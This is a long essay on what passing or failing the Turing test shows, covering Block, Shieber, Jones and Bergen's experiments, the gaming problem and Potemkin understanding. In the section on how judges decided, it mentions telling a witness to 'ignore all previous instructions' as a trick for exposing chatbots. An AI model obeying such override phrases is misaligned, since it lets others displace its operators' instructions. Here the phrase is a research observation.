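Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. He had in mind computers that could store about 10⁹ binary digits, roughly six thousand times as many as the Manchester machine of his day.

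Some people have mistaken this forecast for the pass mark. In 2014, the organisers of an event marking the 60th anniversary of Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving of its poor conversation. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that the organisers relied on the 70% figure, which Turing never offered as a criterion. *Who are you?* (2026) makes the same point. Turing's proposed standard was the comparison with the man and the woman.

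Turing seems to have thought that standard much harder to meet. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to pass the unrestricted test, according to *The Turing Test* (Proudfoot, 2024).

### The polite convention that everyone thinks

Turing answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. The one closest to Searle's concerns came from Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester. In a 1949 lecture, Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet or composed a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew it had done so.

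Turing called this the argument from consciousness. He replied that, in its most extreme form, it implies that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to *be* the machine and feel oneself thinking. Someone who managed this could describe the feelings, but nobody else would be justified in taking any notice. By the same standard, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, under which each person will tend to believe that they think and others don't. Turing allowed that it might be the most logical view, but said that instead of arguing about it for ever, we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

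Turing expected that Jefferson would rather accept the game as a test than become a solipsist. Examiners already use the game, without player B, in oral examinations (viva voce) to find out whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In Turing's example, an examiner asks a witness who has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The witness says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would, and the witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner replies that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind being compared to it, the witness doubts that the examiner is serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing didn't think Jefferson would call a machine that could keep giving such answers an "easy contrivance", like a recording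 of somebody reading a sonnet.

The viva is a good model for testing understanding because each question depends on the last answer. A student who has memorised the sonnet and a page of commentary will soon face a question that neither covers. Psychologists studying the illusion of explanatory depth used harder follow-up questions for a similar reason.

Turing's argument about solipsism is weaker. It succeeds against anyone who says that the only way to know a thing thinks is to be it. But Jefferson could appeal to both of Mill's grounds, body as well as behaviour. He would then avoid solipsism and have a reason to extend the polite convention to his neighbours but not to a computer. Turing's reply shows that nobody could meet Jefferson's standard, but it doesn't show that conversation alone is enough to meet a reasonable one.

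Thirty years later, Searle tried to imagine himself in the machine's place, which Turing had supposed nobody could actually occupy. Haugeland's objection suggests that Searle didn't succeed.

### Machines that think differently

Turing admitted that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away immediately. Turing asked whether a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that we needn't worry about it if somebody builds a machine that plays the game well.

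This answer makes the test one-sided. Passing is evidence of some ability, though it's still unclear which, but a machine that fails may be thinking in its own way. Turing therefore doesn't define thinking as exclusively human, but his test can't help us judge an alien that thinks well and imitates people badly. Later critics, notably Robert French, gave this limitation much more weight.

### What passing was meant to show

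Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, distinguishes behaviourist, inductive and response-dependence readings of what passing Turing's test would establish.

On the behaviourist reading, thinking is just behaving as if one thinks. French read the test this way, and *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes his summary of Turing's claim: "what acts sufficiently intelligent is intelligent". But if passing the test were the same as thinking, no thinking machine could fail it, which is hard to reconcile with Turing's concession that one might. Proudfoot also reports that Turing said in the 1952 discussion, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking".

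A behaviourist can fall back on the weaker claim that passing the test guarantees thinking, even though failing doesn't rule it out. This claim is still very strong, because nothing we later discovered about how a machine that passed worked could change the conclusion that it thinks. Even an imaginary machine that retrieved every reply from a vast stored table would count as thinking if it passed.

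The inductive reading, which Proudfoot attributes to James Moor (1976), treats success as evidence. On this view, a machine that does well gives us reason to believe that it can imitate, or on some versions duplicate, the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. The reasoning is like the argument from best explanation for other minds. Its strength depends on what else could explain the good answers, so learning that the questions were easy or the judges careless can weaken it. This reading fits Turing's viva well, because examiners treat good answers as a sign of understanding and would change their minds if they found that the student had hidden notes.

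Proudfoot rejects both readings. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), she relies on a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself, and that if we can explain and predict what it does, we have little temptation to imagine intelligence. The report then describes an early form of the game, in which a judge plays chess against one person and against another who follows a program on paper. Turing had tried something like it, and said that the judge may find it quite hard to tell the two apart.

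She concludes that Turing thought of intelligence roughly as some philosophers think of colour. They hold that being red is partly a matter of looking red to normal people in normal light. Similarly, on her reading, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game in the actual world. This is meant only as a sufficient condition, so a machine could fail the game and still think. The restriction to the actual world excludes machines that nobody could build, such as the one with the vast table.

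Her reading explains why Turing was so interested in the interrogator's mistakes. Proudfoot asks why a behaviourist would hide two contestants and make one of them lie, when giving the computer a set of cognitive tasks would be simpler. But the design could also be a way to get good evidence about the machine from unreliable judges. Turing worried in 1952 that jurors questioning one hidden witness at a time might say "machine" every time, without proper consideration, to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. Adding a hidden human for comparison makes that strategy useless.

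The 1948 remark is also ambiguous. It is about when we *regard* something as intelligent, which certainly depends on us, but it doesn't follow that whether the thing *is* intelligent depends on us too.

Turing may not have cared much about these distinctions. His friend Robin Gandy said that Turing meant the paper less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda" to persuade people to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently. Jack Copeland quotes Gandy in his introduction to the paper. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) similarly interprets the test as a response to critics. It argues that Jefferson first suggested a test involving gender, and that Turing chose conversation partly as a concession to his opponents.

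The inductive reading is the most useful for judging an actual result, whatever Turing intended, because it lets us ask how good the evidence is.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Many early claims that a machine had passed came from tests with one witness at a time. In the largest, an online game described in *Who are you?*, more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games and 60% of games with a model. Because players can call every witness human, it is hard to know what score would count as guessing.

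Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used Turing's arrangement of two witnesses and one interrogator. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, then repeated the study with 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. They *preregistered* their hypotheses, recording them beforehand so that they couldn't choose ones to fit the results.

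Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator held two conversations on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which witness was human, how confident they were, and why. The program delayed the machine's messages according to their length, since an instant reply would have been an obvious clue. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The median game contained eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

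Jones and Bergen tested two models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-3.1-405B, with two kinds of instructions. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also described the game and supplied recent news. The *persona* prompt added the character of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

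The comparison systems were GPT-4o with the basic prompt and ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA follows simple rules, looking for keywords and often turning the user's words into a question. For example, it might respond to a remark about one's mother by asking to hear more about the family. People tend to attribute human qualities to it anyway, which researchers call the *ELIZA effect*. The percentages below are the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

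| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 72.8% (185 of 254 games) |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56.3% (139 of 247) |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38.2% (47 of 123) |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 27.7% | 42.1% | 35.5% (50 of 141) |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23.3% (31 of 133) |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21.6% (27 of 125) |

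Each game had one human and one machine, and the interrogator had to decide which was the human. Random guessing would pick the machine half the time, so Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if interrogators picked it at a rate not significantly below 50%.

Under this rule, any machine would pass if the judges merely guessed. ELIZA was included to check for this, and interrogators picked it as the human much less than half the time, so they weren't merely guessing. Failing to detect a difference also doesn't show that there is none, so LLaMA with the persona, which the undergraduates picked in 45% of games, may still have been distinguishable from a person. This problem doesn't affect the result for GPT-4.5 with the persona, because both groups picked it significantly *more* often than the real person.

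Whether the other results count as passes depends heavily on the pass mark. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 fell well short of 50%, but interrogators identified it correctly in only about 64% of games, so it did better than Turing forecast for the year 2000.

### How the judges decided

Interrogators most often made small talk, asking about things like the witness's day or job in 61% of games. In half, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style (such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase) or how smoothly the conversation went. Some said they could "just tell".

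These weren't the best ways to identify the machine. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because models learn from so much writing about things like being in love or feeling the wind. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a familiar trick for making a chatbot abandon its role. Few tried either approach, though, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Interrogators were also more accurate when they chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something. People who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at the game.

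All this makes a pass rather poor evidence of understanding. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, although hardly anyone would claim that it understands as much. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, and they didn't expect an AI to be either. So judging a witness to be human is different from finding it intelligent. This is also awkward for Proudfoot's reading if one takes these verdicts as the observers' response to intelligence.

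The persona also had a large effect. Prompting GPT-4.5 to play an introvert who uses slang roughly doubled its success, but is unlikely to have doubled what it understood, since the model was the same with either prompt. The basic prompt may have led a competent model to perform badly. But in that case the difference between the two scores is evidence about acting, and the higher score is evidence about understanding only if the interrogators asked questions that required it.

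Jones and Bergen accept part of this criticism. They suggest that the test doesn't measure intelligence directly but humanlikeness, meaning how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human and doesn't fit their idea of an AI. This would explain how GPT-4.5 could beat real people. Interrogators who couldn't tell the difference would have picked it as the human half the time. They picked it in 73% of games, so reversing their verdicts would have correctly identified the machine in 73%. Jones and Bergen reply that some people also come across as more human than others, and that the real witnesses might have done as well if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

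They still think that success is some evidence of intelligence, to be weighed with other evidence. They argue that a model can't win by simple tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. But if an interrogator judges by slang and typos, a model can win just by using slang more convincingly than the person does. The comparison would rule out tricks only if interrogators asked questions that a model couldn't answer with them, as Turing's examiner did.

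### Longer games and another language

Five minutes is little time to question two witnesses, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study, with 205 Prolific participants and 396 games that all lasted the full 15 minutes. Interrogators picked LLaMA with the persona as the human in 56% of games and ELIZA in 17%. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead, and interrogators picked it in 59%.

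The 73% and 59% rates come from different models, so the drop doesn't show that longer games are harder for machines. LLaMA allows a fairer comparison. Its rate among Prolific participants fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones. A drop of that size could be due to chance, but interrogators in the five-minute studies were also more accurate about LLaMA in longer games. Extra time may help interrogators a little, though it didn't bring their accuracy above the chance level.

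Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues think any time limit departs from Turing's instructions, since he mentioned five minutes only in his forecast, so they set none. They also ran the game between a man and a woman, Turing's standard of comparison. Interrogators correctly identified the man and woman in 16 of 37 games (43%), which is not significantly different from guessing, but identified the computer in 36 of 37 games.

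The first of these results suggests that 50% was a reasonable stand-in for Turing's own benchmark. The second seems to contradict Jones and Bergen. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short games may explain earlier passes, but in their own data, the length of a game didn't predict whether the interrogator was right. A likelier explanation is that they used GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than either model that Jones and Bergen gave a persona in the short games. It also had different instructions, which included using formal language. The experiment is good evidence that one older model, playing one role, failed Turing's test.

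A Finnish study used a newer model and set no time limit either. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, partly because its training data would contain much less Finnish than English, and little of that Finnish would be everyday spoken language. They asked the model to suggest a prompt, and it produced a persona, a young Finnish adult who sometimes writes incomplete sentences, forgets details and avoids lists. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers.

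Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, judges with a modest ability to spot the machine could easily have produced this result, and the study didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to check whether they could spot any machine at all. The study does weaken one explanation of Jones and Bergen's findings, that models pass only because researchers tell them how to seem human, because this model could work out for itself what kind of character would be convincing.

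The judges made similar mistakes to those in California. In 23 of their interim judgements, they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Only 2 of these were right, 15 were wrong, and 6 were undecided. This clue had worked well in earlier imitation games between groups of people, where an outsider's slang often sounds slightly off. The judges were applying a sensible test for human impostors to a machine, which has different weaknesses.

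Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, and that the result depends on the judges as well as the machine. They also think critics who dismiss a pass as mere mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes. An earlier test by Segersven and Ilkka Arminen, with rock climbers, shows some of what a more demanding conversation can reveal. The language model was fluent in climbing slang and knew the facts, but it couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

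## When a passed test misleads

An interrogator sees only a machine's answers, however hard the questions are, and two machines could arrive at the same answers in very different ways. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could converse sensibly for an hour just by looking up its replies.

### The lookup-table machine

Block wanted to refute the view that intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, is just a certain kind of behaviour. A mindless machine might pass Turing's test because the judge was gullible, and an intelligent person might fail because she was paralysed. So he gave his opponents a stronger version of their view, which defined intelligence as the *capacity* to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He also let them assume they could say what counts as sensible without relying on anyone's opinion.

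His machine has this capacity. Its construction and use go as follows.

1. Fix the length of the test at, say, an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To keep that party in character, they might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
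3. They record the whole list on tape.
4. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
5. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

Block's machine takes its replies from a list that contains a sensible response to anything the interrogator might say, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If the machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun for that exact point in the conversation before the test began.

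Block argued that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence even if programmers were behind everything it did, just as a child's intelligence is her own even if her parents did a great deal to produce it. He compared his own machine, by contrast, to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's opening move and plays it against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and so on. He looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't know he is copying the grandmasters' moves.

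In a footnote, Block says that the machine would be just as stupid if its tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo, so the comparison with Jones isn't quite his main point. He thinks the machine lacks "richness" in how it processes information, though he admits that he can't say much about what that richness is.

I think Block's argument is stronger than Searle's feeling that water pipes can't understand Chinese, though the two may sound alike. We know exactly what Block's machine does with a question. Suppose the interrogator asks what 17 plus 5 is in one conversation and what 17 plus 6 is in another. The machine retrieves both answers correctly, but nothing it does to get one helps it get the other. It has no model of addition or of anything else, so it understands nothing if understanding requires an internal model of the thing understood, as Mitchell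 and Krakauer proposed.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called *psychologism*. He excluded only one kind of processing and didn't require any particular kind, so a creature could be intelligent without thinking as we do. He imagined Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be quite different from ours. He thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they were intelligent.

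### What the size of the table shows

A conversation of about 300 words has roughly 1,500 characters. If each character can be any of 30 letters, spaces and punctuation marks, there are 30¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 10²²¹⁶. By comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but the number of meaningful conversations is still enormous. Block's rough estimate assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour-long conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

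This didn't trouble Block, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. One possible counterexample refutes such a claim, even if the laws of physics prevent anyone from building it. So his machine refutes the reading of Turing's test as a definition of intelligence, including the weaker claim that passing guarantees thinking.

The possibility that answers come from a lookup table with 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries does little to weaken the view that passing a test is evidence of understanding, because no such table exists. Students do sometimes hide notes, so hidden notes are a serious alternative explanation for a student's good answers.

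Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, developed this point into a defence of the test in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He accepts that Block is right in principle, but argues that passing can still amount to a statistical proof, given very weak assumptions about what could physically exist. He borrowed the idea from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a questioner who can't check a claim directly asks unpredictable questions about it, and each good answer makes it less likely that the claim is false.

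Applied to conversation, the argument is roughly that an interrogator who may ask anything is sampling from an enormous range of possible conversations. A machine with good replies for only a small part of that range would soon fail, so one that keeps passing very probably has the general capacity to reply sensibly. No physical machine could store all the replies, so it must produce them in some other way.

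Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test a memorising machine could pass. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, as if the speaker were choosing among 32 equally likely words each time. That makes about 16.7 bits a second, so there are about 2^(16.7*t*) possible conversations lasting *t* seconds. A store of *N* bits can't cover more than *N* of them, which gives a limit of

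*t* = log₂ *N* / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber first imagined a store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume, a unit vastly smaller than an atom. The limit for this store is about 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times older, and therefore larger, adds only 0.6 seconds. The limit falls to 27 seconds when he allows for the time a signal takes to cross the store. For a store a mile in radius that holds a terabit in each cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds.

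The same formula shows that the models that have done well in Turing tests are not lookup tables. LLaMA-3.1-405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's experiments, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. A lookup table of that size could cover only two and a half seconds of conversation.

### What Block could reply

Block had already considered the objection that his machine is too big. He suggested that it might fit inside a human head if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, but this doesn't help explain the behaviour of a machine on Earth. He also suggested limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. That wouldn't obviously help either, since Shieber's estimate already assumes the equivalent of only 32 choices per word.

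He also suggested storing the conversations as a tree, with a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say, so that only the interrogator's words need separate branches. If each side does half the talking, this might double Shieber's limits, but even the store that fills the universe would cover well under two minutes of conversation.

His best suggestion was a machine that only had to do as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored, and ramble. Such a machine might combine a relatively small tree with tricks like ELIZA's. Shieber's calculation doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to machines that store everything. Shieber didn't claim to have shown that the test is sufficient for intelligence, only that Block's argument fails to show that it is insufficient. He left open that another argument might succeed.

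Block also described a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It needs no vast table, but he thought it arguably wouldn't be intelligent either, because it would be calculating trajectories rather than thinking about the questions it was asked. This example is much less persuasive than the lookup table, since the computer's internal process has parts that correspond to everything that happens in your brain. Shieber reports that Block later said he had gone too far.

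Block and Shieber agree on one important matter more than their titles suggest. A defender of Turing's test could amend the definition of intelligence to exclude any method whose demands grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend on internal processing. He is right, but someone who treats the test as evidence can readily accept this, because she always took a pass as evidence about what goes on inside the machine.

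A machine couldn't store all the replies it might need in a long, varied test, so one that passes must be using patterns to produce them. But those might be patterns in how people talk about a subject rather than in the subject itself.

### Learning what convinces people

Language models learn from a huge amount of text by people who understood what they were writing about. Their fluent answers are therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the same answers from a creature that had never read anything.

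A good answer is strong evidence of understanding only if a system without understanding would be unlikely to give it. Suppose a system that understands sonnets would answer a question about one well 90% of the time, and a system that doesn't would do so only 1% of the time. A good answer then multiplies the odds in favour of understanding by 90. But if the system without understanding could answer well 60% of the time because it had learned from thousands of essays about sonnets, the same answer, word for word, would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

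Philosophers have discussed this problem mostly in connection with feelings. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine caused a sensation by suggesting that the company's language model LaMDA might have feelings, as Jonathan Birch of the London School of Economics recalls in Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*. Birch and Kristin Andrews of York University in Toronto had discussed the case in an essay for *Aeon*. According to an extract in YFile (2023), York's news site, they argued that LaMDA's training data contain a great deal of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable. We should therefore expect the model's descriptions to meet our usual standards whether or not it feels anything. They called this gaming, but didn't mean that the model intends to deceive anyone or has any intentions at all.

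Birch calls this the *gaming problem*. In an interview, IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he contrasted language models with mice. If a mouse's behaviour suggests that it has feelings, the best explanation is that it does, because we needn't worry that the mouse has learned everything that people find persuasive. (An animal can still pick up unintended cues, as Clever Hans, a horse famous for its arithmetic, did from his questioners.)

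The gaming problem seems to me more serious for feelings than for understanding. A model can write what a person in pain would write without being in pain, and the rest of the conversation may not reveal this. But to write what a good mathematician would write about a *new* equation, it has to get the solution right as well as the style. Imitating someone who understands a subject, over a wide enough range of unfamiliar questions, may well require some of that person's abilities. So the problem is worst for questions on which sounding right is enough, such as the small talk that interrogators favoured in Jones and Bergen's experiments.

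### Tests that are harder to game

A test is hard to game if a system that had only learned what people usually say would probably fail it. Andrews and Birch considered a model that kept returning to its own feelings whatever the prompt, even when the user wanted advertising copy. That behavior would be harder to explain as imitation of how a person would reply.

In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) say they think that current models' statements about their own pain or desires are not good evidence, partly because the models were trained on so many human statements of that kind. They suggest training models to answer questions about themselves whose answers researchers can check. For example, researchers have already trained a model to estimate how likely it is to answer a question correctly, and they can compare its estimates with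 its results. Perez and Long hope that a model that learns to answer such questions accurately will also report accurately on things researchers can't check.

Perez and Long combine this with safeguards: filtering the training data so that the model has less to imitate, asking related questions in different contexts, checking whether similar models give similar reports, and looking inside the model for states that match its reports.

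These measures help, but each has limits. A model that has thoroughly learned to play one character will also answer consistently, so checking for consistency exposes bad imitations more reliably than it rules out good ones. Filtering text about pain out of the training data might leave a model unable to discuss pain coherently, and Perez and Long say that a model's report about pain is worth little unless it can.

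Understanding is easier to test than pain in this respect, because a test of understanding can still work when the model has read everything people have written about the subject, as long as the questions are new. An examiner can write a problem after the model's training has ended, or change a familiar one so that the usual answer is wrong. She can also ask the model to use an idea it has just explained.

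### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this last kind. In its opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplies a word that doesn't rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymes, it correctly says no. A person who gave the same explanation would hardly make that mistake. The paper calls such a failure a *potemkin*, after the fake Potemkin villages.

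A short exam can test whether a person understands haikus, even though nobody can check how she would classify every possible poem, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. A student who thinks the lines should have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in all her examples, so a few questions are enough to reveal it.

Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. Let *X* be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function *f* from *X* to {0, 1}, where 1 means a string is valid under that interpretation and 0 means it is not. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and *F*ₕ the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions *S* such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* must be *f*\*. A person who misunderstands the concept will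 therefore get at least one question in *S* wrong. A machine has *potemkin understanding* if it agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* but not on all of *X*.

Suppose people make only two mistakes about haikus. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three-line poem counts. Asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku is then a keystone question, because people with either misunderstanding say yes and only those who know the rule say no. But a machine might count a poem as a haiku only if it has the 5-7-5 pattern *and* mentions an animal. It would pass this test by saying no, yet it would wrongly reject any haiku that doesn't mention an animal.

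An exam designed for people is valid for language models if the models' possible interpretations are the same as people's. In their abstract, Mancoridis and colleagues say *only* if, which is too strong. A machine that accepted every poem of fewer than a hundred syllables would have a misunderstanding that no person has, but my one-question exam would reveal it. The exam only needs to reveal any misunderstanding the machine might have. We can't assume it does just because it works on people, and that is enough to cast doubt on many inferences from exam scores.

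### Defining a concept and using it

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each concept and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could use the concept in three kinds of task.

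In the classification task, the model classified examples as instances of the concept or not. The literary examples included competition poems published after the models' training had ended. Economics students wrote the game theory examples, and the bias examples came from Reddit posts that hired psychologists had labelled. In the generation task, the model produced an instance under constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and the word "gravity". In the editing task, the model changed an example to make it an instance or to stop it from being one.

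The table gives each model's failure rates on concepts it had defined correctly. A model that guessed would get half the classification questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the failure rates on those questions so that guessing would score 1.

| Model | Classify (doubled) | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
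| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The overall classification score of 0.55 therefore means that models got about 28% of the questions wrong. That is a lot of mistakes for systems that had just given correct definitions, but they still knew a good deal about how to use the concept.

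Stating a definition may be too easy an exam. We might not trust a student who could state the quadratic formula until we had seen her use it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated longer exams, which also required several correct classifications, and checked whether models that passed could answer ten more questions correctly. Passing a longer exam predicted this only modestly better than giving a correct definition did.

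The researchers also tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or no consistent idea at all. Nine models produced examples and non-examples of each concept, then judged their own answers in a separate conversation. Their average inconsistency score was 0.22, where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself about a third of the time.

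Mancoridis and colleagues take these results to show that misunderstanding in language models reflects a deeper incoherence. That explanation fits GPT-4o better than some of the other models. OpenAI's o3-mini scored only 0.03 for incoherence, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 but failed about half of the editing tasks. DeepSeek-R1's failures on those tasks were probably not caused by inconsistent interpretations of the concepts.

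A further experiment needed no human graders. A model that had answered a standard benchmark question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and wrote a subtly wrong version of each answer. It then graded the answers, and any grade that didn't match whether the answer was meant to be correct counted as a potemkin. About 31% of grades were mismatches, which Mancoridis and colleagues doubled to get a score of 0.62. They call this a lower bound, because it misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own bad answer. But they had told the model to mark an answer correct only if its reasoning was completely correct too. A strict grader might reject an answer over a slip unrelated to the concept, so it isn't clear that every mismatch shows a misunderstanding.

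### How much the failures show

The biggest gap in the evidence is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people, who might also fail them. They respond to this concern with selected examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. The ABAB poem is a convincing example, but many of the other tasks are harder. One was to make a three-by-three table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes that no player could improve on without making another worse off. Someone who understood Pareto optimality could still get this wrong on the first attempt.

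The generation scores suggest that the difficulty of the task mattered a lot. Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task in game theory but only 18% of those on psychological biases, and Claude 3.5 failed none of the bias tasks. These percentages are very rough because each comes from about ten answers. In classification, however, the biases were the worst subject for every model except Llama 3.3, which did slightly worse on literature. The "correct" classification of a bias was the majority opinion of three psychologists about a stranger's Reddit post, and a competent person might reasonably disagree with it.

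The formal definition is also so strict that a machine has potemkin understanding if it disagrees with the correct interpretation about a single string, however well it does on everything else. By that standard, a poet who once miscounts the syllables in a haiku doesn't understand haikus. We would normally call this a slip in performance and consider her competence intact. The definition doesn't allow for such slips, so we can't use it to distinguish them from failures that show a model never had the concept.

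All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or early 2025, so we shouldn't apply their failure rates to newer ones. A model that could both define and use all 32 concepts would not have potemkin understanding of them in any sense that matters. But its success wouldn't justify testing a thirty-third concept by asking only for a definition. To know whether a short exam is enough for a particular model, or for an alien, we need to know how it tends to go wrong, and we can't learn that from an exam that works on people because of how people go wrong.

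## When a failed test misleads, and tests not built on humans

A machine that has misunderstood a subject in some way people don't may pass an exam designed around human mistakes. A machine, an animal or an alien that understands the subject but isn't much like a person may fail it. Turing conceded that a thinking machine might fail his imitation game, but this didn't trouble him. The cognitive scientist Robert French made that possibility the basis of his case against the test.

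### The Seagull Test

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agreed with Turing that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent. But he thought a machine could pass only if it had experienced the world as people do, and he explained the problem with a fable.

On a Nordic island, the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flying. Moving through the air isn't enough, since a thrown pebble does that, and neither is staying aloft, since clouds do that. Having wings and feathers isn't enough either, because penguins have both. The philosophers give up on a definition and devise a test instead. They will track a seagull on one radar screen and a supposed flying machine on another, and if they can never tell which is which, the machine can fly.

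The radar hides feathers and beaks, much as typed messages hide the body in Turing's test, but it still shows how each object banks, glides and lands. So aeroplanes, helicopters, bats and beetles all fail the test. Anything that passes can fly, but an islander who treated failure as proof that something can't fly would be wrong about nearly everything that flies.

French thought conversation reveals who is human in the same way. A *subcognitive* question draws on associations that people pick up over a lifetime without noticing. He suggested asking witnesses to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the surname of a glamorous film star. An interrogator could ask a sample of people the same questions beforehand and see which witness's ratings were closer to theirs. A Martian who had learned English from a grammar and a dictionary might know exactly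 what "glamorous" means and still see nothing wrong with "Flugly".

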